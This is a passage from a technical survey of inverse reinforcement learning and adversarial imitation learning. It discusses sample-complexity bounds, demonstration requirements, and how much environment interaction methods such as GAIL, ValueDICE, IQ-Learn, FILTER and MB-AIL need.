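### When mistakes or states are missing from the data

At $p=0.99$, 100 demonstrations contain no bad choice with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. When this happens, the likelihood keeps rising as $g$ grows, so the estimated gap is infinite. The observer can conclude only that the gap is probably large, since a gap of 3.5 would produce such a record only about 5% of the time.

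The true gap is 4.6. If the observer discards the clean records, the remaining estimates average about 4.2 and none exceeds 4.6, because one bad choice in 100 gives an estimate of 4.6 and two give 3.9. If the observer keeps the clean records but caps the gap at 10, the average rises to about 6.3. With a cap of 5, it is about 4.5. Scarce data therefore produce a systematic error as well as a random one, and the direction of the systematic error depends on how the observer chooses to treat clean records. Unlike the reward bias defined earlier, this error disappears with more data. With 1,000 demonstrations, the probability of a clean record is less than one in 20,000.

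Rarely visited states cause a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli bound the probability that some state the expert can reach appears in none of $N$ independent trajectories. Suppose there are $n$ such states and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least $q$. All $N$ trajectories miss a particular state with probability at most $(1-q)^N$, so the probability that they miss at least one state is at most $n(1-q)^N$. With 50 states and $q=0.01$, this bound falls below 5% at 688 trajectories. Longer trajectories raise $q$ but take more of the expert's time.

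One visit to a state is also far too few to measure a preference there. Suppose the expert passes through a state in 1% of trajectories and chooses well there 90% of the time. An observer who estimates each state separately needs about 111,000 trajectories to estimate that state's gap with a standard error of 0.1.

Small errors in the estimated policy can also hide a simple pattern in the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or low-rank (built from a few underlying patterns). If an observer estimates the policy from action frequencies and then computes a reward that fits the estimate exactly, true zeros can come out as small nonzero numbers, so the computed reward is no longer sparse. The paper therefore calculates how large the estimation error could be and defines a larger, "robust" set of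 rewards that allows for it.

### Matching the expert's return

The engineer's purpose is the least demanding because it does not require finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method relies on this, as does Syed and Schapire's 2007 game-theoretic method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a guarantee of this kind for feature-matching methods that allow an entropy bonus.

As in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, policies with close feature expectations have close returns, so the remaining step is to account for sampling error. The observer averages the feature totals over the demonstrations, and this average is some distance $e$ from the expert's true feature expectations. The learner chooses the policy whose feature expectations are closest to the average. These are also within $e$ of the average, because the expert's are, so the learner's and expert's feature expectations are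 within $2e$ of each other. If the allowed weight vectors have length at most $B$, the two policies' returns differ by at most $2Be$.

The distance $e$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{v/N}$, where $v$ is the variance of the feature totals from one demonstration to the next, summed over the features. Halving the guaranteed loss therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in this rate. In the two-action example with one feature that marks the good action, $v$ is $p(1-p)$. This is also the Fisher information, but here a small value reduces the number of demonstrations needed instead of increasing it. Including the entropy bonus adds a loss proportional to $\beta$, which the designer can remove by setting $\beta$ to zero.

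The guarantee requires that the true reward be in the allowed class and that the learner be able to work out the feature expectations of any policy it considers. Working these out requires known dynamics or practice in the environment, and the count of demonstrations doesn't include either.

### A reward that makes the expert optimal

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sets the stricter goal of finding a reward that depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal. It shows that on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples are enough for $n$ states and $k$ actions.

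Komanduru and Honorio take the expert's policy as known and use these samples to estimate the dynamics, so the samples are not demonstrations in the usual sense. Ng and Russell's inequalities compare the expert's action in each state with every alternative, so the observer also needs to know which states the alternatives lead to. No number of demonstrations can provide that information if the expert never takes the alternatives.

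Their proof assumes that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least $b$ in every state. Their algorithm finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that gives the expert's action an advantage of at least 1 under the estimated dynamics. If the errors in the inequalities' coefficients are at most $\varepsilon$, this sum is at most $1/(b-\varepsilon)$, and the advantage under the true dynamics is smaller by at most $\varepsilon/(b-\varepsilon)$. This reduction is at most 1 when $\varepsilon\le b/2$, so the expert's policy remains optimal.

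The number of samples grows as $1/b^2$. If the expert's action can at best tie with some alternative, $b$ is zero and no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated dynamics can make the expert's action look worse than that alternative.

The full formula is very pessimistic. For 10 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $b=0.1$ and a 10% chance of reaching each state from the start in one step, it requires more than 400 billion samples for 95% confidence. The $n^2$ rate also depends on that chance staying constant as the number of states $n$ grows. With a fixed number of actions, the chance must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, so the requirement grows at least as fast as $n^3$ for data that always begin in the same state. The $n^2$ rate better suits an observer who can start the process in any state.

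In a second paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) prove that no method can succeed in general with fewer than about $n\log n$ samples, where $n$ is the number of states. They construct a large family of two-action problems with very similar dynamics. Each problem has its own reward that makes the expert's action optimal in that problem and in no other, so finding a correct reward means identifying the problem. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often any method can do this from a given number of samples. For 100 states and 2 actions, the lower and upper bounds are about 460 and 53,000 samples, ignoring constant factors, which leaves a wide range.

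### Recovering every compatible reward

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the analyst's problem of recovering the feasible set. They count an estimated set as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in the true set has a neighbour in the estimated set that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, action and time step, and vice versa. For rewards between −1 and 1, episodes of $T$ steps and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of samples required is of order

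$$\frac{T^3nk}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+n\right).$$

They prove that no method can do better in general and that uniform sampling achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the expression comes to about 52 million.

Each sample here is a query to a generative model. The observer chooses any state, action and time step, and receives a random next state and the action the expert would take in the chosen state. A ten-step demonstration gives less information than ten such queries, because the expert decides which states it visits and the observer never sees the results of actions the expert doesn't take.

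Estimating the dynamics takes most of the samples. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert always maximises return, so every action it takes must be optimal, however rarely the expert takes it. This assumption makes the policy easier to learn, but it gives a single mistake great weight. In the two-action example, one bad choice would be taken as proof that the two actions are equally good.

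Restricting the rewards can make the problem harder. In one of Metelli and colleagues' counterexamples, the expert's action leads to one of two states with nearly equal probability. Suppose it leads to the first state with probability slightly above one half, while the alternative action leads to each with probability exactly one half. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert must value the first state at least as much as the second. But if the observer estimates the expert's probability of reaching the first state as slightly below one half, they will conclude the opposite. The estimated set of rewards is then at a distance of at least 1 from the true set, even though the error in the dynamics is tiny. This jump does not occur if rewards can also depend on the action, because a small bonus for the action is enough to explain the choice.

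### A faster rate for reward weights

The economist wants the weights $\theta$ themselves, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper has the most direct results on how many demonstrations are needed to estimate them. It assumes that the temperature and dynamics are known, the number of steps is finite, and the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi$ with $d$ known features. Each sample is a complete, independent expert trajectory.

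There are two natural ways to estimate $\theta$. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Min-max IRL, the basis of maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL, chooses the weights under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable return, where return includes the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data.

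The soft-optimal formula explains why. For an episode without discounting, it gives

$$-\beta\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=V_t(s_t)-r_t(s_t,a_t)-E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})].$$

If the dynamics are deterministic, the expected value of the next state is just its actual value. Adding up the steps then cancels every value except the first:

$$-\beta\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=V_1(s_1)-\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The left side is $\beta$ times the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises. For a fixed starting state, the right side is the shortfall that min-max IRL minimises. Random dynamics add a term equal to the difference between the value of the state the expert reached and the expected value of the next state. This term averages to zero over unlimited data but not in a finite sample, so the two methods can return different weights.

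Random dynamics also make maximum likelihood harder to compute, because its objective can be non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-state example in which the objective is 1.29 at one setting of the weights, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. The min-max objective is always convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

Their main result concerns how quickly the error falls. At the solution, the expected features of the soft-optimal policy match the average features in the demonstrations, unless the solution lies at the edge of the allowed range. Let $C$ be the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the min-max objective. Near the solution, an error $\Delta\phi$ in the average features leads to an error $\Delta\theta\approx C^{-1}\Delta\phi$ in the weights. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the feature totals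 across demonstrations, the expected squared error, weighted by the curvature, is then

$$E[\Delta\theta^\top C\,\Delta\theta]\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma C^{-1})}{N}.$$

If the expert is soft-optimal for one of the allowed rewards and the dynamics are deterministic, then $\Sigma=\beta C$ and the right side is $\beta d/N$. Random dynamics make the right side larger because they add variation to the feature totals that carries no information about preferences. This limit follows from classical statistics for very large samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a bound of the same order, up to a factor for the confidence level, holds with high probability at finite sample sizes.

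The $1/N$ rate is called "fast" because earlier bounds on excess risk shrank only as $1/\sqrt N$. Excess risk is how much worse the estimated reward does on the training objective than the best allowed reward. The earlier analyses bounded the error in the objective itself, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The newer one relies on the objective being shaped like a bowl near its minimum, so weights that are off by $1/\sqrt N$ raise it by only about $1/N$. The faster rate helps anyone who wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour, because the excess risk is $\beta$ times the excess Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution of trajectories is from the expert's. With 10 features, the large-sample formula $d/2N$ gives a divergence of 0.01 after 500 demonstrations, which means that no event's probability differs by more than about 7 percentage points between the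 two distributions. But the typical error in a weight still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, as in the two-action example.

No method can improve on the fast rate in the deterministic case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough $N$, every estimator has some possible true weights for which its weighted squared error is at least a constant times $\beta d/N$ with probability at least one half. This holds even if the observer already knows that the true weights lie in a small neighbourhood. The constant in their proof is only about 0.00014, so the result establishes the rate but not how many demonstrations a project should plan for. With random dynamics, they leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

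### What the weighting hides

Weighting the error by curvature hides differences in how hard the reward gap is to estimate. In the two-action example with $\beta=1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of the estimated gap is $1/(Np(1-p))$, so their product, the weighted squared error, is $1/N$ for any $p$. With 400 demonstrations, it is 1/400 whether $p$ is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, but the standard error of the gap is 0.10 at $p=0.5$, 0.17 at $p=0.9$ and 0.50 at $p=0.99$.

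This is the right measure for imitation, since an error of 0.5 in a gap of 4.6 barely affects the choices. It can mislead when the goal is to predict behavior in a changed situation. Suppose an employer adds a bonus of 4.5 to the bad action. The true gap falls to about 0.1, and the agent will choose the good action 52% of the time. An observer who underestimated the gap by one standard error will predict 40%, and one who overestimated it by the same amount will predict 65%. This error comes from sampling rather than ambiguity, because the original choices were too one-sided to give a more precise estimate of the gap.

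The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which grows as the curvature in the flattest direction shrinks. For the two-action example, the constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof give a minimum of about 300 demonstrations at $p=0.5$ and 7,500 at $p=0.99$, for 95% confidence. A minimum makes sense because the smooth approximation fails when the demonstrations include too few bad choices. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but its bound loosens as the range of allowed weights widens. When the record contains no bad choices, the estimate goes to the edge of that range, as it did with the caps of 5 and 10.

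Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for demonstrations that miss some states, because with linear features a choice in one state is evidence about weights that also apply elsewhere. They assume some curvature in every direction, which means that every change to the weights changes behaviour. When this assumption fails, the analysis still applies to the combinations of weights that affect behaviour. If the expert is not soft-optimal for any allowed reward, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights at the same rate, but those weights may not describe what the expert wants.

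*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then uses a least-squares rule to select one reward compatible with that policy. The accuracy depends on the size of the policy class, measured by how many policies are needed to approximate every policy in the class.

### Does IRL need fewer demonstrations than cloning?

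If the goal is only to imitate, the natural comparison is with behavioural cloning, whose weakness is supposed to be that small mistakes compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this weakness is less general than many researchers had thought. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in a finite class $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

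$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$. The length of the episode does not appear separately, whereas the standard analysis of cloning multiplies the error by it.

The proof uses whole trajectories. A clone loses no reward until it first departs from the expert, and after that it can lose at most $R$. Until then, the clone and the expert visit the same states, so the clone is as likely to depart when it acts alone as when its choices are checked along the expert's path. Training on the expert's states therefore limits the clone's loss when it acts alone.

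Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same as episodes got longer. The gap between the expert's reward and the clone's did not grow significantly with episode length. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the correct order, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert.

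Errors can still compound if the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. They can also compound if the policy has separate parameters for every time step, because $\log|\Pi|$ then grows with episode length. For experts who randomise, the bound on the shortfall generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, and Foster and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable in general.

Knowing the dynamics does not always help either. Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where each of the $T$ steps can earn a reward of up to 1. Every method has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $T/N$ on these problems, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what to do during training.

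A learner that knows the dynamics needs fewer demonstrations when a simple reward leads to a complicated policy. Suppose an expert takes the shortest route to an unknown goal in a maze with 100 cells and four moves, with a known rule for breaking ties. A behavior-cloning learner that considers every possible policy chooses among $4^{100}$. With $R=1$, Foster and colleagues' formula guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 11,400 demonstrations. A learner with a map can work out the best policy for each of the 100 possible goals and choose among only those, which reduces the formula's requirement to about 660 demonstrations. A single demonstration is enough if it continues until the expert reaches the goal and stops.

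The learner needs fewer demonstrations because it has fewer policies to choose from, and the map lets it list those policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show more generally that maximum-likelihood IRL is cloning restricted to the policies that are soft-optimal for some allowed reward. With deterministic dynamics and $d$ features, both methods have an error of order $d/N$ if their assumptions hold. The better choice depends on whether a few features describe the expert's reward or its policy.

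IRL has a more decisive advantage in some other problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite work by Simchowitz and others showing that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the errors of a broad class of cloning methods can grow exponentially with episode length in the worst case. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid this by matching the expert's features directly, provided the true reward is in its reward class and there are enough demonstrations to estimate those features. But most robots lack an accurate model of their surroundings, so a learner that needs fewer demonstrations for this reason often needs more practice instead.

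## How much practice in the environment learning needs

A learner with an accurate model of its environment can calculate the best policy for any reward. Without a model, it has to find that policy by trial and error, and most IRL methods have to repeat this search many times.

### The loop inside IRL

Maximum causal entropy IRL compares the features in the demonstrations with those that an agent trained on the current reward would produce. It has to train an agent again after every small change to the reward weights.

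Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game in which one player picks a reward $f$ and the other picks a policy $\pi$:

$$\min_\pi\max_f\ J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$. If no allowed reward scores the expert above the learner, the learner does at least as well as the expert under the true reward, provided the true reward is one of those allowed. In the traditional version, the reward player makes a small change each round and the policy player responds with the best policy for the new reward. Each response is a full reinforcement learning problem, so the method replaces the fairly easy task of imitation with a series of harder ones.

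If each of 20 steps offers two branches of a tree and the current reward guess is zero except at one final branch, the learner gets no hint until it reaches the right one of about a million endpoints. Swamy and colleagues prove that traditional IRL algorithms can need a number of interactions that grows as $k^T$, for $k$ actions and $T$ steps, even though the demonstrations already show where the expert went.

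### Shorter loops and discarded experience

GAIL shortens the loop by making only one small improvement to the policy between discriminator updates, but it still has to explore. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out that even if the discriminator always supplied the true reward, GAIL's small steps would eventually have to find the best policy for that reward. In practice the reward also keeps changing. In their experiments with a method of this type, the discriminator repeatedly found new differences between the learner and the expert during the first 100,000 interactions.

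GAIL also uses each piece of experience only briefly. It updates its policy with TRPO, an algorithm that estimates how to improve a policy from actions that policy has just taken. Each update changes the policy, so the learner discards the data and collects more. The discriminator's objective also requires samples from the current policy.

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues reported that GAIL could learn most tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from about 200 expert transitions (single recorded steps), 50 from each of four trajectories. But it could need as many as 25 million steps of its own practice in the simulator. Replacing TRPO with PPO, a later algorithm of the same kind, cut this to about 10 million in one comparison. A real robot taking 20 steps a second would have to run continuously for about two weeks to complete 25 million steps.

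### Reusing old experience

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an algorithm by Kostrikov and colleagues, stores the learner's transitions in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from it.

For the policy they use TD3, an off-policy algorithm, which means that it can learn from actions that other policies chose. It learns a Q-function by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

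The next state $s'$ depends only on the state, the action and the dynamics, so a transition from early in training is still valid. But the reward goes out of date as the discriminator changes, so the algorithm recalculates it with the latest discriminator whenever it draws a transition from the buffer.

The discriminator compares the demonstrations with samples from the buffer instead of with new trajectories. Because it trains on the same data repeatedly, it can easily overfit. Kostrikov and colleagues add a penalty on steep gradients to prevent this.

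In tests on MuJoCo tasks with four demonstrations and ten random seeds, the algorithm needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as GAIL on average. It outperformed GAIL on every task when both were limited to a million steps. The algorithm also treats the ends of episodes differently from GAIL, so replay may not account for the whole improvement.

### What the replay discriminator matches

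Replay has a less obvious drawback. GAIL's discriminator compares the expert with the current policy, but when it is trained on the replay buffer, it compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that contributed data. The optimal discriminator is then $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_R)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_R$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the mixture.

One can recover the original comparison by multiplying the contribution of each buffer sample by the importance weight

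$$\frac{p_\pi(s,a)}{p_R(s,a)},$$

which is the probability of the pair under the current policy divided by its probability in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues give this formula but leave the weight out of their algorithm. Both probabilities are hard to estimate, the weights can make the updates very noisy, and the algorithm worked well without them. The noise is easy to understand. If a state-action pair makes up a tenth of the current policy's behaviour but only a thousandth of the buffer, each sample of it has a weight of 100, and a few such samples can dominate an update.

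A one-step task shows the effect of leaving out importance weights. Suppose the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, while the learner always went left during the first half of training and now always goes right. The buffer contains equal numbers of each action, just like the demonstrations, so $D$ is one half for both and doesn't push the learner towards either. With importance weights, the left moves in the buffer would have a weight of zero and the right moves a weight of two. $D$ would then be 1 for left and one third for right, which would push the learner back towards the left.

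Without the weights, the correction comes late. As the learner keeps going right, right moves come to outnumber left moves in the buffer, and the discriminator starts to favour left moves. The algorithm therefore matches the learner's accumulated history, rather than its current behaviour, to the expert's behaviour. If the policy stabilizes, its behaviour gradually fills the buffer and the difference between history and current behaviour disappears, which is probably why omitting the weights did little harm in the experiments.

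Comparing the expert with the buffer is fully justified in one setting, where the policy used is drawn at random from all those produced during training. Swamy and colleagues analyse a variant of their own method that makes this comparison, and their guarantee applies to such a random draw. In the left-right example, the random draw matches the expert, but the latest policy, which engineers usually deploy, doesn't.

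The mixture matters more when the goal is to recover the reward itself. The AIRL-style reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ becomes $\log(\rho_E/\rho_R)$, so it depends on the learner's behavior earlier in training as well as on the expert's.

### Folding the reward into a Q-function

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) criticised earlier work for changing the objective in ways that can drastically alter its optimum, in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. The criticism applies to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which two of them had worked on. Their alternative, ValueDICE, keeps the original objective but expresses it in a form that does not require new experience.

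Let $p_\pi$ and $p_E$ be the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, rescaled to sum to 1. The KL divergence between them is the largest value that any function $x(s,a)$ can give to

$$E_{p_\pi}[x]-\log E_{p_E}[e^x].$$

The first term can be estimated without running the current policy in the environment if we write $x$ in terms of another function $\nu$, as $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma E[\nu(s',a')]$, where $a'$ is the learner's choice in $s'$. The later values of $\nu$ then cancel along the learner's trajectories, as the potentials do in potential shaping. The first term reduces to $(1-\gamma)E[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$, which requires only starting states and the policy's first action. The demonstrations supply the data for the rest of the expression. ValueDICE adjusts $\nu$ to increase the whole expression and the policy to decrease it, without an explicit reward or a separate reinforcement learning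 step.

The derivation is exact, but training is less tidy. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identify three problems:

- The logarithm of an average makes gradients from small batches biased.
- When demonstrations are scarce, ValueDICE adds replay samples to the objective, which again changes the distributions being matched.
- The change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training.

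*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) describes the assumption as requiring the learner's samples to come from a stationary distribution of states and actions. In its experiments with four types of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ValueDICE was sensitive to the type and could fail to learn the expert's policy. Sun and colleagues' own version recovered the expert's policy from one trajectory and, like behavioural cloning, needed no practice in the environment.

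SQIL, a 2019 method by Reddy and colleagues, keeps reinforcement learning but has no discriminator. It gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every learner transition a reward of 0, stores the two kinds in separate buffers, and learns a soft Q-function from both. If half of each batch comes from each buffer, the average reward for a state-action pair is the fraction of its samples that came from the expert. This fraction is $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_R)$, which is also the output of the best replay discriminator. SQIL therefore avoids training a classifier but still matches the same mixture of past policies to the expert.

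IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the soft-optimal formula directly. A soft Q-function determines the value $V$ and the policy, and it also determines a reward,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma E[V(s')].$$

An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions alone and compute the reward from the Q-function at the end. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this avoids alternating between updates to a separate reward and policy.

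Swamy and colleagues object that a Q-function includes the effects of the dynamics, so these methods use samples to learn the dynamics only to subtract them out later. The objection is stronger when the demonstrations come from different machines. In the corridor, the Q-value of going forward in A is 0.9 for a robot that always moves when it tries to, but about 0.74 for one whose wheels slip half the time, leaving it in place. The reward for that move is zero in both cases, so one reward function can explain both robots' behavior even though each needs its own Q-function.

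### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues address the exploration problem directly by placing the learner in states taken from the demonstrations, so that it practises in situations that good behaviour is likely to reach.

One version works backwards through the episode. It starts the learner in a state that the expert reached just before the end, tries the available actions and chooses a policy for that last step. It then starts the learner one step earlier and chooses a policy for that step, using the policy already chosen for the later steps, and repeats. In the 20-step tree, this takes two trials per step, 40 in total, instead of a search among a million endpoints. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions per round grows only polynomially with the length of the episode.

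Unlike cloning, this method takes later mistakes into account. In one example, an agent moves along three rows and earns a reward for staying in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, a clone will still go straight on the first step because the expert did. A learner that practises the whole sequence will discover that moving up first keeps it in the top two rows even if it then slips.

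The method has two drawbacks. First, the learner rarely practises in states that its own mistakes would lead to, so in the worst case its total loss grows with the square of the episode length, compared with linear growth for traditional IRL. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which mixes starts in expert states with ordinary starts. Second, someone has to be able to put the learner in any chosen state. Many simulators allow this, but it is hard to place a walking robot in mid-stride at the right speed.

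In tests on five simulated tasks, including two large mazes, FILTER learned good policies faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five, with 25 demonstrations and ten runs per method. In the mazes, FILTER worked best when every episode started in an expert state. For locomotion, an even mix of expert states and ordinary starting states worked better, perhaps because the learner also has to practise getting up to speed.

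The locomotion tests were deliberately difficult for cloning. With 25 clean demonstrations, a clone already matched the expert, so the experimenters sometimes replaced the learner's chosen action with a random one. The results are good evidence that FILTER needs less practice than GAIL, but weaker evidence about whether an engineer with 25 demonstrations and a predictable machine needs any practice.

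### Competing with the expert instead of the optimum

Ren and colleagues observe that IRL does not need the best policy for each reward guess. Suppose a small tree has four endpoints, and a guess assigns 1 to the expert's endpoint, 2 to another, and 0 to the one the learner currently reaches. The guess only needs to score the expert above the learner, which it does. An ordinary reinforcement learner will still search for the endpoint worth 2, and if the next guess moves the 2 elsewhere, it will have to search again.

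It is enough for the learner to match the expert's score on average over the guesses. Over many rounds, the reward player's updates ensure that its guesses show the gap between learner and expert almost as well as the best single candidate reward would. Because the true reward is one of the candidates, the learner's average shortfall under it is at most its average shortfall on the guesses, plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate.

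This allows Ren and colleagues to use hybrid reinforcement learning, which fits the Q-function to a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions. Their model-free algorithm, HyPE, only needs to start episodes from the usual starting states, although its guarantees are weaker than those for expert-state resets. A second algorithm, HyPER, also learns a model of the dynamics. On simulated control tasks, both needed significantly less interaction than GAIL-style methods and consistently outperformed FILTER and IQ-Learn.

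Adding expert data to the buffer does not always prevent wasted exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a standard learner in the tree still has to try the paths the expert did not take to discover that their rewards are low. It proposes making the Q-function pessimistic about unfamiliar states, so that the learner avoids them without having to try them first.

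For the expert's own states, a simpler change is to compute the target for $Q(s,a)$ from the action the expert took next. The usual target depends on the action that the learner's current policy would take, which may be a poor one early in training. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) makes this change and also puts expert transitions in the learner's buffer. Together, the two changes significantly sped up learning on MuJoCo tasks.

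### Learning a model of the environment

If the learner can practise only a little in the environment, it can use that practice to build a model and then plan in the model. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses an algorithm of this kind, MB-AIL. After each episode, MB-AIL updates its guess at the reward and keeps every candidate model that explains the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted return. If that prediction is too high, running the policy will produce evidence against the model, so optimism leads the learner to explore the parts of the environment that matter for choosing a policy.

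Suppose that the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, and that the true dynamics and reward are among the candidates. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return is

$$\frac{1+\sigma^2 c}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{c}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $c$ measures the complexity of the candidate models and rewards, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in return under any policy and reward considered. Guarantees that depend on the variance are called second-order. With $c=100$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 12,400 episodes for the highest possible variance, 0.25, and 2,400 for a fully deterministic system. Learning needs fewer episodes in a predictable environment because each episode reveals more about the dynamics.

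Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much interaction is needed, and MB-AIL comes close to it when demonstrations are few. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, which makes sense because a learner with enough demonstrations can clone the expert without any practice.

A neural-network version was then tested on three MuJoCo tasks with 64 expert trajectories and three random seeds. The main comparison was with OPT-AIL, a 2024 method that explores optimistically but does not learn a model.

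| Task | Steps, MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Return, MB-AIL | Return, OPT-AIL | Return, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 60,000 | 210,000 | 3,451 | 3,439 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 120,000 | 320,000 | 4,170 | 4,238 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 90,000 | 220,000 | 5,816 | 2,014 | 5,885 |

The step counts are approximate and cover the practice each method needed to reach its best performance. On Hopper and Walker2d the two methods' returns are similar, so using the model cut practice by roughly two-thirds. On Humanoid, OPT-AIL reached only about a third of the expert's return, so the step counts understate MB-AIL's advantage. All these counts are far below the 25 million of 2018, but better algorithms may not explain the whole difference, because the learners also had 64 trajectories instead of four thinned ones.

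### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

An obvious way to save practice is to clone the expert first and then improve the clone with adversarial imitation. Several groups have found that this barely helps, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward, which still starts at random. Their bound on the learner's shortfall after $K$ policy updates includes the term

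$$\frac1K\Big[\big(J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi_1,r)\big)-\big(J(\pi_E,r_1)-J(\pi_1,r_1)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $r_1$ is the initial reward and $\pi_1$ is the clone. This measures how badly the initial reward misjudges the expert's advantage over the clone. A good clone paired with a random reward will be trained away from what it has learned.

The term depends only on differences in return, which potential shaping leaves unchanged, so the initial reward can be any shaped version of the true one. For a soft-optimal expert with $\beta=1$, the logarithm of the expert's policy is such a version. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, CoPT-AIL, clones the expert's policy and uses $\log\pi_1(a|s)$ as the initial reward. This reward can fail in a new environment, as it did with the swapped destinations, but here it only has to give learning a good start in the original environment.

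With this choice, the reward term shrinks in proportion to $1/(KN)$ for $N$ expert trajectories. The bound also contains a factor for how much more often the clone visits any state than the expert does, which can be very large if the clone tends to stray from the states the expert visits. The analysis assumes that the learner can calculate each policy's Q-function exactly, so $K$ counts updates, and the theorem doesn't give the number of environment steps each update would take.

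Xu and colleagues counted environment steps in experiments on eight tasks from DMControl, a set of simulated control problems, using 10 or 20 expert trajectories and three random seeds per task. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as FILTER, HyPE, IQ-Learn and the other methods on all eight tasks, and on four it came close to the expert with significantly fewer interactions. When they pretrained only the policy and not the reward, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on some tasks.

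### What the 1/K + 1/N bound controls

Zhou and colleagues' 2026 algorithm appears to have an error of order $1/K+1/N$ with $K$ episodes of practice and $N$ expert trajectories, even if the expert behaves randomly. Halving the error would then take twice as much data of each kind, whereas under most earlier guarantees for adversarial imitation it took four times as much practice.

The algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, reuses all past transitions to estimate a Q-function, adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions and updates the reward after every episode. It penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy and the reward for being large. These penalties give the objective the kind of curvature that produced the fast rate for reward weights.

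The error in the bound refers to the penalised objective. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, this is

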